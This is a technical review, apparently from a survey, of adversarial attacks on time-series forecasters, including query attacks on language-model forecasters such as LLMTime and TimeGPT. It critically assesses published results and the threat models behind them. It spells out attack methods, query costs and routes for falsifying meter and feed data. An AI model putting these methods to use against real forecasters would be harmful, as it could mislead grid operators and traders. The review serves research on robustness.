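The first part keeps the waves in the altered window close to the original ones, and the second brings the waves in the forecast close to the target's. The attack minimises a weighted average of L_time and L_freq, and results are usually best when L_freq has 50% to 70% of the weight. After each update, it clips the edit to at most 0.25 in normalised units. One formula in the paper compares the attacked forecast's waves with those of the clean forecast, which would pull the attacked forecast back towards the clean one. The paper's algorithm compares them with the target's waves instead, and this is presumably what Feng and colleagues ran.

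They tested the attack on six datasets, with forecasts of 96 steps. The table gives the mean absolute distance between the forecast and the attacker's target for PatchTST, a Transformer, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. The four ETT datasets record the temperature and load of electricity transformers.

| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
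| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| ETTm2 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.221 | 0.185 | 0.169 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

Fre-CW comes closest to the target every time, but its frequency loss improves on C&W by only 0.007 to 0.016. On most of the datasets, switching from signed steps to direct optimisation makes a bigger difference. The attacks rank in the same order on DLinear, the second forecaster tested. Because DLinear is linear, the researchers could have computed the best possible attack on it by quadratic programming and shown how much the tested attacks could still improve.

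The choice of target makes these results hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues set it to the true future plus 10% of its absolute value. An attacker cannot know this target, and it is very close to the truth. The data are normalised, so typical values are about 1 or less in size, and a perfect forecast would be only about 0.1 from the target. On ETTh1 the attacked forecast is still 0.340 from the target. Moving the forecast towards the target therefore mostly meant moving it towards the truth, so the attack may well have made the forecaster more accurate. A target far from both the truth and the clean forecast would have been a better test.

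Feng and colleagues also ran an untargeted version, which aims only to make the forecast worse, on two of the datasets. They state that C&W and Fre-CW beat the older methods. This holds for ETTh2, where Fre-CW raised the mean squared error from 0.274 to 0.523 and PGD raised it to 0.461. On ETTh1, PGD did best, with an error of 0.574, and even FGSM did slightly better than Fre-CW, with 0.520 against 0.513. The evidence that the frequency loss helps untargeted attacks is therefore split between the two datasets.

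### Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker who lacks the forecaster's parameters can train a substitute, compute edits that fool it, and hope that they also fool the real model. This works to the extent that the two models' errors respond to edits in the same way. *GENADA* (2026), which covers time-series classification, not forecasting, recommends training the substitute on the same data as the real model and, if possible, giving it a similar architecture. It also trains a generator to produce the edits.

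Attack results vary greatly between forecasters. The FGSM edits that raised TimesNet's error by 85.88% raised the error of three other forecasters by an average of 0.17%. The edits from Jiao and colleagues' method, which did the most damage to TimesNet, lowered the other models' error by an average of 0.89%. Much of that decrease comes from SegRNN, a recurrent model whose error fell under every attack. It fell even under a Bayesian search that had barely affected TimesNet, so the cause may lie in SegRNN or its baseline figure. But FGSM also had little effect on the other two models, raising their errors by 1.49% and 2.04%.

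Edits transferred better on other data. Su and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which each recorded value had to keep the same alteration in every window that included it. This made all the attacks weaker. On electrical transformer data, FGSM raised the error by 6.1% on the model it was computed for and by 4.28% on the others, so about 70% of the effect carried over. The share was 55% on household and business electricity data and 19% on traffic data. On the electrical transformer data, edits computed on SegRNN or on FreTS, a fairly simple network, did about twice as much damage to other models as edits computed on TimesNet or a Transformer.

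These tests favored the attacker, who knew the true future values and had a substitute trained on exactly the same data as the victim model. In Liu, Liu and Jiang's traffic experiments, a substitute-model attack raised the error to about 2.3 times its clean level (a 56.67% drop in performance on their scale), a far larger effect than Su and colleagues saw on traffic data. The forecasters and the limits on the edits differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim about how well attacks transfer.

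### Learning from queries

An attacker who can query the real forecaster doesn't need a substitute model. nVITA, an earlier attack by Chen and colleagues, alters only n values in a window and finds them by differential evolution. It generates a set of candidate edits, queries the model with each, recombines the best and repeats. Xiao and colleagues ran it with n = 1 and allowed the edit to be as large as 20% of the average range of a window. They measured damage by the relative squared error, which is 1 for a forecaster that always predicts the average. On German electricity data, altering a single value raised a recurrent network's error from 0.541 to 0.883, while FGSM, which altered every value, raised it to 1.134. On oil prices, the single edit had almost no effect.

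nVITA took 3.5 seconds to find that one value on the electricity data and up to 16 seconds on the oil data, compared with 0.004 seconds for FGSM. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a small network on 100 of nVITA's edits to propose new ones in under a second without further queries. The network's edits raised the electricity error to 0.620. Multiplying them by 1.75 raised it to 0.769, but this gave the attack a larger budget than nVITA had. On the exchange-rate and oil data, the network chose the same value as nVITA at most 20% of the time.

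An attacker can also use queries instead of the gradient. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, add a small random signal to the window, measure the change in loss, and divide it by each entry of the signal. Because the same change is divided by every entry, the signs of the result either all match those of the random signal or are all reversed, and the query only determines which. Even so, the attack harmed forecasters built on language models more than random noise of the same size did.

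Natural Evolution Strategies, a more thorough method, average over many random directions u₁ to uₙ:

∇L ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [L(window + σuᵢ) − L(window − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

A direction gets a large weight in the average if moving along it raises the loss and moving against it lowers the loss. Testing each direction takes two queries, so 200 queries are enough to test 100 directions. A window of 96 steps and seven variables holds 672 numbers, so 100 random directions give only a rough estimate of the 672 gradients.

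*TSFAdv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes this search more efficient by treating the input as a sum of waves. It measures how sensitive forecasters are to changes in each wave's magnitude and phase (which sets when the wave peaks), then uses the results to guide its choice of random directions. If ten waves account for most of a model's sensitivity, the attacker has to estimate about 20 numbers for each variable instead of 96. Limited to 200 queries, the attack achieved median gains of 38.78% and 26.47% on two measures of distortion across seven forecasting architectures.

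The first measure, dynamic time warping, is the distance between two series after stretching and compressing them in time to align them as closely as possible. The second, slope misalignment error, compares their directions of movement. Both capture distortions of shape that squared error can obscure. However, dynamic time warping barely penalizes a forecast that puts the evening peak an hour late, which could be an expensive mistake for a grid operator. The gains also can't be converted into percentages of squared error, so we can't use them to rank *TSFAdv* against the gradient attacks.

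### What the attacker needs in practice

The caps in these papers are not comparable either. Su and colleagues limit each change to a percentage of the value itself, so a solar plant's zero readings at night cannot change. Feng and colleagues cap changes at a fixed amount in normalised units, Xiao and colleagues at a share of the window's range, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues at 2% of the dataset's mean. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* scales its cap by the window's variance, and variance is in squared units. Unless the data are standardised first, recording power in watts instead of kilowatts makes every value a thousand times larger but the cap a million times larger.

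Nearly all the attacks share a threat model in which the attacker can overwrite any value in the input window just before each forecast. In practice this takes write access to the database that holds the readings, or to the software that passes them to the model. Someone with that access could often change the forecast itself, or the order based on it, without using gradients. Altering the input makes more sense if other people check the forecasts but not the data, or if the attacker supplies the data, as an outside company might supply a price feed.

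An attacker can sometimes get knowledge of the model more easily than access to its data. If an operator uses a public model without retraining it, an attacker can download the same weights and compute exact gradients on another computer. If the operator rents forecasts from a commercial service, an attacker may be able to open an account and query the same model. Time then limits the number of queries. Traffic sensors like those in Liu, Liu and Jiang's data report every five minutes, and a 200-query attack at one query a second takes more than three minutes.

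## Attacks on probabilistic, multivariate and language-model forecasters

Gradient attacks suit forecasters that produce one fixed forecast per input window and whose parameters the attacker knows, but many forecasters in use are different. DeepAR, a recurrent network in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, forecasts by random sampling, so two runs on the same window give different numbers. A multivariate forecaster predicts many series together, so an attacker can change the forecast of one series by editing another. Commercial pretrained forecasters such as TimeGPT run on a company's servers, so outsiders can query them but cannot compute their gradients.

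### Forecasts made of sampled paths

At each step, DeepAR predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, draws a random value from the normal distribution they define, and feeds that value back in as if it were an observed value. Repeating this up to the forecast horizon produces one possible future, or path. The software draws hundreds or thousands of paths and averages the quantity the user needs. A trader might average the return after ten days. Someone pricing a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price, averages the payoff, which is zero on every path where the share ends below that price.

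Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, let the attacker choose any such quantity, which they call a statistic χ, and push its average towards a target t. The attack looks for the edit δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · distance(E[χ(y)], t)

Here E[χ(y)] is the average of χ over the paths y that the forecaster draws from the altered window, and c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the edit small. The attack runs the search with many values of c and keeps the best edit within the size limit.

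*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) extends the formula to several statistics at once, so an attacker can target the spread of a forecast as well as its centre. Suppose a share is equally likely to gain or lose 1%. An option to buy it at today's price then pays 0.5% of the price on average. If the share is instead equally likely to gain or lose 5%, the option pays 2.5% on average. The average forecast change is zero in both cases, so someone who checked only the average would miss an attack that made the option look five times as valuable.

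The attacker needs the gradient of the average over random paths with respect to each reading, but in general no formula gives that average. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare two ways to estimate the gradient from samples.

For example, suppose a one-step forecaster draws the next value from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 + 0.6·z and standard deviation 1, where z is the latest reading. If z is 2, the mean is 2.1. It rises by 0.6 for each unit increase in z, so the correct gradient is 0.6. The score-function estimator multiplies each drawn value y by the rate at which its log-probability rises with z, here 0.6 × (y − 2.1). A draw of 3.1 gives an estimate of 1.86, and a draw of 1.1 gives −0.66. These two average to 0.6, but single estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the average of 50 draws still has a typical error of about 0.2.

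The reparametrisation estimator separates the randomness from the model. The attacker draws a standard normal number η first and writes the sampled value as

y = μ + η·σ

With η fixed, the path is an ordinary function of the window, and the attacker can differentiate it like any other neural forecast. In the example, y = 0.9 + 0.6·z + η, so every draw gives a gradient of 0.6. In a real network, μ and σ depend on earlier draws, so the gradient varies from path to path, but usually much less than with the score function.

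Reparametrisation needs a statistic that changes smoothly. The chance that a share reaches a set price is estimated as the fraction of sampled paths that reach it. A tiny edit to the input almost never changes which paths do, so reparametrisation gives a gradient of zero. The score-function estimator still works for this statistic. Dang-Nhu and colleagues list it among those that traders use, but they report attacks only on smooth statistics.

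### Trading and electricity experiments

For the trading tests, Dang-Nhu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000. The network took 241 prices as input and forecast the next ten. They measured the size of an edit by squaring each proportional change, adding the squares and taking the square root. An edit of size 0.1 could therefore change one price by 10%, or all 241 by about 0.64% each.

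One attack was designed to turn "sell" or "uncertain" labels into "buy", and the reverse. At a perturbation size of 0.1, the reparametrisation attack succeeded about 80% of the time and in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. But the labels were fairly easy to change. A stock counted as a "buy" if the 95% confidence interval for its average forecast return lay above a threshold. That interval covers only the error from averaging 10,000 paths instead of infinitely many, not the risk that the stock falls, so many of the "confident" labels rested on small differences in expected return.

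In another test, a trading strategy bought the ten stocks with the highest forecast returns and sold short the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, it gained just under 1% per ten-day trade. Edits of size 0.016, equivalent to changing a hundred prices by 0.16% each, were enough to cause a loss. But the attack set its targets using the true returns over the following ten days, so that the strategy would buy the stocks that would do worst and short those that would do best. An attacker who knew those returns could make more money by trading on them than by altering a rival's forecasts.

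Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare the attack to trade-based manipulation, in which a trader moves a price by buying and then selling. Such a trader can change today's price but not the 240 before it, and the trades may also move the later prices being forecast. The experiment altered the whole price history but not the later prices. This is much more like an intruder changing the fund's database than a trader manipulating the market, and the fund could detect the tampering by comparing its records with published prices.

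The test on electricity data used a DeepAR model that forecast a customer's use over the next 24 hours from the previous 168. The attacker aimed to move the forecast for the 18th hour up or down by half. With an input change of size 0.8, the median forecast rose by about 15% or fell by about 20%. If the researchers measured size as they did for share prices, this allows a change of about 6% to every reading. The downward attacks often left the first hours of the forecast almost unchanged, because they targeted only the 18th. An operator who checked those early hours against new readings would then have little reason to doubt the rest.

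A customer could plausibly falsify this series by tampering with the meter, but would need a copy of the forecaster. The customer would also have to choose each false reading before knowing the later ones, whereas the tested attack chose all 168 together.

### Changing one forecast through other series

A forecaster that predicts many series at once can use each series to predict the others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, asked whether an attacker could change the forecast for one series by altering only the others. Suppose a model forecasts one household's electricity use as 0.7 times its latest reading plus 0.2 times its neighbour's. An attacker could raise the forecast by 1 kilowatt by adding 5 kilowatts to the neighbour's reading, compared with about 1.4 to the household's own. Altering the neighbour's reading would not affect a forecaster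 that predicted each household from its own record alone.

Their attacker solves this problem:

minimise ‖E[χ(y)] − t‖²

subject to

- no single value moving by more than η
- at most κ series containing any change
- no change to the target series

The statistic χ depends only on the forecast of the target series. The limit on how many series the attacker can alter makes the problem hard, because the attacker must choose which to alter as well as how. With 370 customers and one target, there are about 55 billion ways to choose five of the other series to alter.

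Liu, Park and colleagues offer two approximations. The deterministic attack first uses PGD to find an edit to all the series. It then adds up the absolute changes in each series, keeps the edits to the κ series with the largest totals and restores the other series to their original values. The remaining edits may be far from the best ones for those κ series, because PGD optimized them together with the edits that were later removed.

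The probabilistic attack learns which series to alter. For each series i it learns a probability rᵢ of making any change, and a normal distribution from which to draw the change. With d series and learned weights γᵢ, the probability is

rᵢ = κ · √γᵢ / √(d · (γ₁ + … + γ_d))

These probabilities never add up to more than κ, so the attack alters at most κ series on average, but a single draw can alter more. With ten series, κ = 5 and equal weights, the attack has a 50% chance of altering each of the nine non-target series, and about a quarter of draws alter six or more.

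They tested both attacks on DeepVAR, a multivariate model related to DeepAR, using ten series from each of four datasets: occupancy of San Francisco traffic lanes, electricity use, New York taxi rides and Wikipedia page views. They scored the forecasts by weighted quantile loss, which compares nine quantiles of the forecast distribution with the true value. The table gives the change in this loss relative to no attack.

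| Dataset | Deterministic, κ = 1 | Deterministic, κ = 5 | Probabilistic, κ = 1 | Probabilistic, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | +20% | +102% | +50% | +214% |
| Traffic | −4% | +21% | +6% | +19% |
| Taxi | +8% | +67% | +20% | +58% |
| Wikipedia | +48% | +159% | +86% | +205% |

Altering a few series can clearly spoil the forecast of another, but the effect depends heavily on the data. On the traffic data, the deterministic attack slightly improved the forecast when it altered one series or three. Liu, Park and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic attack is generally stronger. This holds for the electricity and Wikipedia data, but on the taxi data the deterministic attack did more damage at every setting above κ = 1. With nine candidate series, there are only 126 ways to choose five, so the researchers could have tried them all and measured how far each approximation fell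 short of the best choice.

Some of the smaller effects are uncertain. The 20% rise on the electricity data is an increase of 0.06 in the loss, which is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.2 around each figure. Each attack was also run with two targets, half and double the clean forecast, and only the larger error was reported, whereas a real attacker would have to pick a target before knowing the outcome.

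The attack edits few series, but the edits can be very large. The cap η was half the largest value in the past record. If that maximum covers all ten series, as the formula suggests, the attack could change a small customer's reading by several times its normal size, although the paper describes the edits as hard to perceive.

An outsider could make these changes more easily in some datasets than in others. A few electricity customers could tamper with their own meters to distort a neighbour's forecast, which is more realistic than breaking into the neighbour's meter. Anyone can request Wikipedia pages with a bot, but that is an environment attack and cannot alter the 120 days already in the window. The same is true of the paper's example of an investor who buys other companies' shares to mislead a forecast for one stock. Lane sensors and taxi records belong to public agencies, so an outsider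 would have to break into their systems.

### Querying language-model forecasters

A language model predicts the next token of a text, so it can forecast a time series written as text. LLMTime writes the series as a string of digits and has a general language model continue it. Time-LLM trains a small module that converts the series into a form a frozen language model can use. TimeGPT is often grouped with them, but its developer, Nixtla, trained it on time series from the start.

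Liu, Jiang and colleagues attacked all three with their two-query method, which compares the forecasts from the clean window and a randomly altered one. They designed it to make the forecast resemble white noise, random values with the same mean and standard deviation as the window, rather than to maximise the error. The attack moves every value in the window by 2% of the dataset's mean.

The experiments covered LLMTime (with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 or Mistral), Time-LLM (built on GPT-2) and TimeGPT. Each forecaster took 96 time steps as input and predicted the next 48. As a control, the researchers added Gaussian noise of the same intensity as the attack. The table gives the mean absolute error for two of the forecasters.

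| Dataset | GPT-4, clean | GPT-4, noise | GPT-4, attack | TimeGPT, clean | TimeGPT, noise | TimeGPT, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| ETTh2 | 0.267 | 0.303 | 0.327 | 0.297 | 0.301 | 0.312 |
| Istanbul traffic | 0.779 | 0.864 | 1.214 | 1.201 | 1.204 | 1.218 |
| Weather | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.556 |

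Across the six forecasters and five datasets, the attack raised the mean absolute error by a median of 22%, compared with 6% for noise. It raised the error more than noise did in all but two of the 30 cases, LLaMA 2 on ETTh2 and Mistral on the weather data.

The attack's advantage over Gaussian noise is surprisingly large, given that it learns only which of two opposite random patterns to use. Part of the advantage may arise because the attack moves every value by the full 2%, while Gaussian noise leaves many values nearly unchanged and moves a few a long way. A better control would have moved every value by 2%, up or down at random. The significance of a 2% edit also depends on the data. Major currencies usually move by less than 1% in a day, so 2% is a large edit for exchange rates, and noise alone raised GPT-4's error on them by 20%.

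Liu, Jiang and colleagues also attacked two ordinary neural forecasters, iTransformer and TimesNet, and concluded that language-model forecasters are generally less robust. This was true of LLMTime with GPT-4 on every dataset, but of TimeGPT on only some. TimeGPT's error rose by 3% on ETTh1 and 1% on Istanbul traffic, while iTransformer's rose by about 4% on both. The language models tested are several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

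Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, paid $99 a month for 10,000 calls to TimeGPT, so the two queries for one window cost about two cents. They ran the same attack on energy data with a perturbation scale of 0.2, and TimeGPT's mean absolute error rose by 28% on transformer temperatures, 59% on demand in Northern Illinois and 175% on Romania's national consumption. They checked that the attacks had succeeded before testing their defence on them, so these figures don't measure how often the attack works.

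Getting the altered window into the forecaster is the harder part. Ma and colleagues point out that energy forecasters take data from smart meters, sensors and outside feeds, and that deployed solar inverters have had flaws that let intruders falsify their output. But one meter or inverter contributes almost nothing to the total for Northern Illinois or Romania. To alter those series by the amounts tested, an outsider would need access to the operator's combined feed or to a very large number of devices.

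### Pretrained forecasters under gradient attack

Ma and colleagues also attacked Google's TimesFM 2.0, a public model with 500 million parameters whose gradients they could compute, on the Northern Illinois data. Their attacker did not know the true future values, so the attack pushed the forecast towards zero. The query attack had raised the mean squared error from 0.182 to 0.330. With the same perturbation scale, FGSM raised it to 0.454 and PGD to 0.673.

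*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* compares six pretrained forecasters, including a smaller TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai, on eight datasets ranging from solar power to US births. It uses PGD where gradients are available, and a query attack called SimBA. SimBA tries a small step in one direction and keeps it if the forecast moves further from the clean one. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, then moves on to a new direction. The table gives the median rise in error over the eight datasets as a multiple of the clean error, so 1 means the error doubled.

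| Forecaster | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (200M) | 31.4 | 1.93 |
| Moirai | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| TimeMoE | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.35 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 1.31 |

A low figure can reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on every dataset, even though only PGD uses the model's parameters. TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, and the researchers suspect that this switching disrupts the gradient. PGD results then understate the damage an attacker can do. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which blocks ordinary gradients, so the researchers attacked them only with queries. The evidence of robustness is strongest for UniTS, since both attacks had little effect on it on most datasets.

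The huge figure for TimesFM should also be read with caution. The study's cap on input changes scales with the window's variance, so unless the researchers standardised the data first, the attack could change a series with a standard deviation of 10 by up to ten standard deviations. The result also depends on the model's version, as the study found the 200-million-parameter TimesFM more fragile than the 500-million one. When Ma and colleagues tested the larger model, PGD multiplied its mean absolute error by only 2.6.

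The models rank differently under other attacks. Shi and colleagues tested TimesFM and Time-LLM with the query attack of Liu, Jiang and colleagues and with GenIAS, a generator of realistic anomalies. They measured each forecast's squared distance from the clean forecast, relative to the clean forecast's variation. On the Northern Illinois data, GenIAS moved TimesFM's forecasts by 1.28 on this scale and Time-LLM's by 10.42. On a set of household readings, the figures were 1.11 and 5.42.

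The attacks made large changes to the inputs. By the same measure, the query attack changed the Northern Illinois input by 2.42, or roughly 1.6 standard deviations per reading. On a dataset of individual electricity customers the figure was 519,363, probably because some customers' use hardly varies and the measure divides by that variation. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only some of the meters. That assumption suits the customer data, where one compromised meter can supply the whole series, but not the regional total.

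Attacks that aim for a particular forecast are less successful. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* set targets by halving, doubling or flipping the clean forecast, or by adding a steady drift. PGD closed 58% to 80% of the distance to these targets on TimesFM. SimBA hardly moved Chronos's forecasts towards any of them and pushed the forecasts away from some. Changing only part of the forecast was harder still. When the target differed from the clean forecast only in the last quarter of its length, PGD left UniTS's forecast about seven times as far from the target as the clean forecast had been. The clean forecast already matches such a target everywhere else, so any change there increases the distance.

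When a PGD attack could alter half of the readings, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 steps raised the error under attack more than sevenfold, although longer windows made forecasts from unaltered readings more accurate. The forecasts were usually most sensitive to the latest readings, which someone at a sensor can still falsify.

The study suggests that such edits could come from a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder alters data on its way to the model. This is a particular concern for rented forecasters because each input window has to leave the operator's network, though proper encryption should prevent such an attack. Outsiders could influence a few of the series without breaking in, for example by placing orders that appear in a shop's sales figures. They could hardly change the number of births in the United States, so they would have to falsify that record.

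## What overlapping windows and a fixed past forbid

Gradient and query attacks mostly treat each input window separately, as an attack on an image classifier treats each photograph. A live forecaster reads a stream, which limits an attacker in three ways. Successive windows overlap, so a forecaster that runs every hour on the last 96 hours of data uses each reading in 96 forecasts. Once the forecaster has used a reading, the attacker can't change it. The attacker also has to act before the values being forecast exist.

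Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) gave an early description of this position in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker sees only the part of an input that has already arrived and can alter only the part still to come. The longer the attacker waits, the more of the input it knows and the less it can alter. As a compromise, they ran an ordinary attack on complete recordings and trained a recurrent network to predict that attack's edits from the part heard so far. They tested this on a speech-command recogniser, so how well it works on a forecaster remains open.

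### Contradictory edits to one reading

Suppose a shop forecasts the next day's sales every evening with the rule

0.8 × today − 0.3 × yesterday + 0.5 × the day before

An attacker wants every forecast to be as high as possible and can change each sales figure by up to 1. The best edit to any single window raises the newest and oldest figures and lowers the middle one, which adds 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6 to the forecast. The table shows these edits for three successive evenings.

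| Forecast for | Monday's figure | Tuesday's | Wednesday's | Thursday's | Friday's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Friday | | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Saturday | | | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The attacker has to raise Wednesday's figure for Thursday's forecast, lower it for Friday's and raise it again for Saturday's. The attacker's aim stays the same, and these changes conflict only because the figure moves back one place in the window each day. An attack designed to increase squared error adds another source of conflict, because it pushes a forecast up if it was too high and down if it was too low.

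If each figure can be changed only once, the attacker has to add up the change's effects on all the forecasts that use it. Raising Wednesday's figure by 1 changes the next three forecasts by 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, a total gain of 1. The same is true for every day, so the best plan is to raise every figure by 1, which raises each forecast by 1 instead of 1.6. An attacker who begins on Wednesday can't change Monday's and Tuesday's figures, which are already recorded, so the first forecasts rise by less. Thursday's rises by 0.8 and Friday's by 0.5, and forecasts rise by the full 1 only from Saturday.

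How much these limits constrain an attacker depends on where the attacker gets in. Someone tampering with a meter can't escape them. An attacker with write access to the sales database could raise Wednesday's figure one evening and lower it the next, but Su and colleagues point out that repeated edits to the same entry are easy to detect. Comparing the database with a copy from the previous evening would reveal them. An intruder on the connection to a rented forecasting service has more freedom. If each request carries a complete window, the intruder can alter each one differently without changing the operator's database, and only the service could notice, by comparing successive requests.

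Anand and Pappas represent an attack as one signal added to the data stream, so by definition a false reading has the same value in every window that contains it. However, their algorithm computes the edits for one window at a time and measures the error against the true future. In their electricity test, they attacked 50 points spread over a year. If the points were evenly spaced, they were about 175 hours apart, so the 84-hour windows never overlapped and no reading could be given two different false values.

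They also tested an attack that needs no copy of the forecaster and multiplies every value in the window by the same factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the alarm threshold. On San Francisco traffic data, this gave a mean absolute error of 0.261, compared with 0.069 for PGD. Their formula for the factor requires the true future values, so the factor changes from one window to the next. But an attacker could use one factor throughout, like a meter that always reads 10% high, and overlapping windows would then agree on the values they share.

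### Adding up gradients across windows

Su and colleagues use the term "temporally unified adversarial perturbations" for edits that give each timestamp a single change, shared by every window that contains it. In a neural forecaster, the effects of a change are not fixed weights as they are in the shop's rule, so the attacker adds up gradients instead:

g(t) = Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂z(t), summed over every window i that contains z(t)

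Here Lᵢ is the squared error of the forecast made from window i. If g(t) is positive, a small increase in the reading raises the total error of those forecasts, even if it lowers the error of some. In each of ten rounds, the attack moves every reading by 1% of its value in the direction that increases the total, then recomputes the gradients with all the edits in place. It also uses a momentum term like the one in MI-FGSM. One gradient calculation per window gives a term of g(t) for every reading in that window, so the attack takes about as much computation as PGD.

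The attack was tested on the forecasters FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer. The windows and horizons were 96 steps long, and the attack could change each value by at most 10%. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the four models, for an attacker with full access to each model.

| Dataset | No attack | Best adapted rival | Unified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.408 | 0.434 (+6.4%) | 0.452 (+10.9%) |
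| Electricity | 0.204 | 0.221 (+8.4%) | 0.256 (+25.7%) |
| Traffic | 0.570 | 0.588 (+3.1%) | 0.625 (+9.5%) |

The unified attack raised the error of every model on every dataset more than any rival attack did. Much of the large average increase on electricity comes from iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by 15% to 24%. The unified attack's edits also transferred better between models. On ETTh1, edits computed on one model raised the error of the others by an average of 6.48%, compared with 4.31% for the best rival. In Su and colleagues' plots of the unified edits to one sample, those computed on different models looked alike, whereas MI-FGSM's did not.

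However, the comparison put the rival attacks at a disadvantage. They computed a separate edit for each window, and to make these edits consistent, the researchers picked one of the conflicting changes to each reading at random. Each reading belongs to 96 windows, so a window of 96 readings keeps, on average, only one of the changes computed for it. The other 95 were computed for neighbouring windows. Taking the most common direction among the 96 proposed changes would have been a fairer adaptation, and it is close to what adding up the gradients does. The comparison therefore shows that coordinating the edits works much better than not coordinating them, but it doesn't show that this way of coordinating them is the best.

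The same experiments give some idea of how much damage depends on contradictory edits. On the traffic data, FGSM and the method of Jiao and colleagues roughly doubled TimesNet's error when they could alter each window independently. After the random pick, they raised it by only 3.8% and 1.2%, while the unified attack raised it by 15.5%. This is one model on one dataset, and an extreme case, since few attacks in these tests doubled a model's error. Still, an operator who judged TimesNet by the unconstrained figures would greatly overestimate the damage someone could do by tampering with a sensor.

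Even the 15.5% result depends on future values that a live attacker would not have. The last window to contain the reading from hour t ends at hour t+95, and the forecast made from it reaches hour t+191. To choose the change for hour t, the attack uses the true values of those later hours, almost eight days of data that do not exist at hour t. It also optimises the changes to the whole test set together, so the change to one reading depends on changes to later readings. Su and colleagues describe a simpler version that computes each change as a reading arrives, but its formula still includes windows that are not yet complete.

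A live attacker would have to estimate the missing values. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) describes the same three limits for mobile networks and reports that good estimates let an attacker raise the forecaster's loss 2.4-fold, compared with 3.1-fold with perfect knowledge. Without such estimates, the unified attack suits someone who already has the whole record, such as an insider who falsifies an archive before the operator uses it to compare forecasters.

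### Choosing when to attack

A live attacker may want to alter only a few readings, since each alteration is another chance to get caught. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing which readings to alter as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The attacker watches the first part of a stream without acting and lists the k most promising inputs. It then attacks any new input that is at least as promising as the weakest on the list, puts the new input in the weakest one's place, and stops after k attacks.

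Two attacks on a long stream yield on average at least 42.7% of what the best two would have yielded in hindsight, provided the inputs arrive in random order and the attacker can tell on arrival how much an attack on each would yield. Mladenovic and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers. Electricity demand tends to peak at the same times each day, so electricity readings don't arrive in random order and the guarantee does not apply to them.

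INTARG, the attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, makes a similar choice for a forecaster of household electricity use. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts one step ahead from minute-by-minute data. The system keeps a rolling buffer of recent data, dropping the oldest value as each new one arrives, and computes a prediction interval for the next step. The attack goes ahead when

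W(t) ≥ T(t)

where W(t) is the width of the current interval and T(t) is a high quantile of the recent widths. With a target rate of 10%, T(t) is the width that only a tenth of recent intervals exceeded. The threshold moves with the data, so the share of steps attacked stays near the target when conditions change. On the chosen steps, INTARG alters the input with FGSM or one of two iterative methods.

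Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that the rule selects moments when the forecaster is confident and that larger widths indicate higher confidence, but wider intervals indicate lower confidence. A forecast of 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts is more confident than one of 0.5 to 4 kilowatts with the same coverage. INTARG takes its intervals from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), a method designed to adapt their width to the amount of noise, and its developers acknowledge that the intervals widen in volatile periods. The rule therefore selects the moments when the forecaster is least certain. Those may still be good times to attack, because many of the chosen steps fell at peak demand, when a wrong forecast can cost more, and a large error attracts less suspicion when people expect one.

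The mistake matters more for the main result, that attacking fewer than 10% of steps produces an error up to 2.42 times the baseline. The baseline is the error under Krishan and colleagues' attack, which ignores uncertainty, at a similar attack rate, rather than the forecaster's normal error. The scores cover only the attacked steps, and the researchers don't report the error on those steps without an attack. Errors tend to be larger when intervals are wide, so the steps INTARG attacked probably had large errors to begin with.

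Choosing which steps to attack could by itself produce a ratio of this size. Suppose the RMSE is 0.05 on nine-tenths of the steps and 0.20 on the volatile tenth. An attacker who changed nothing would score 0.20 by picking the volatile steps and about 0.079 by picking steps at random, so the first method would look 2.5 times as effective.

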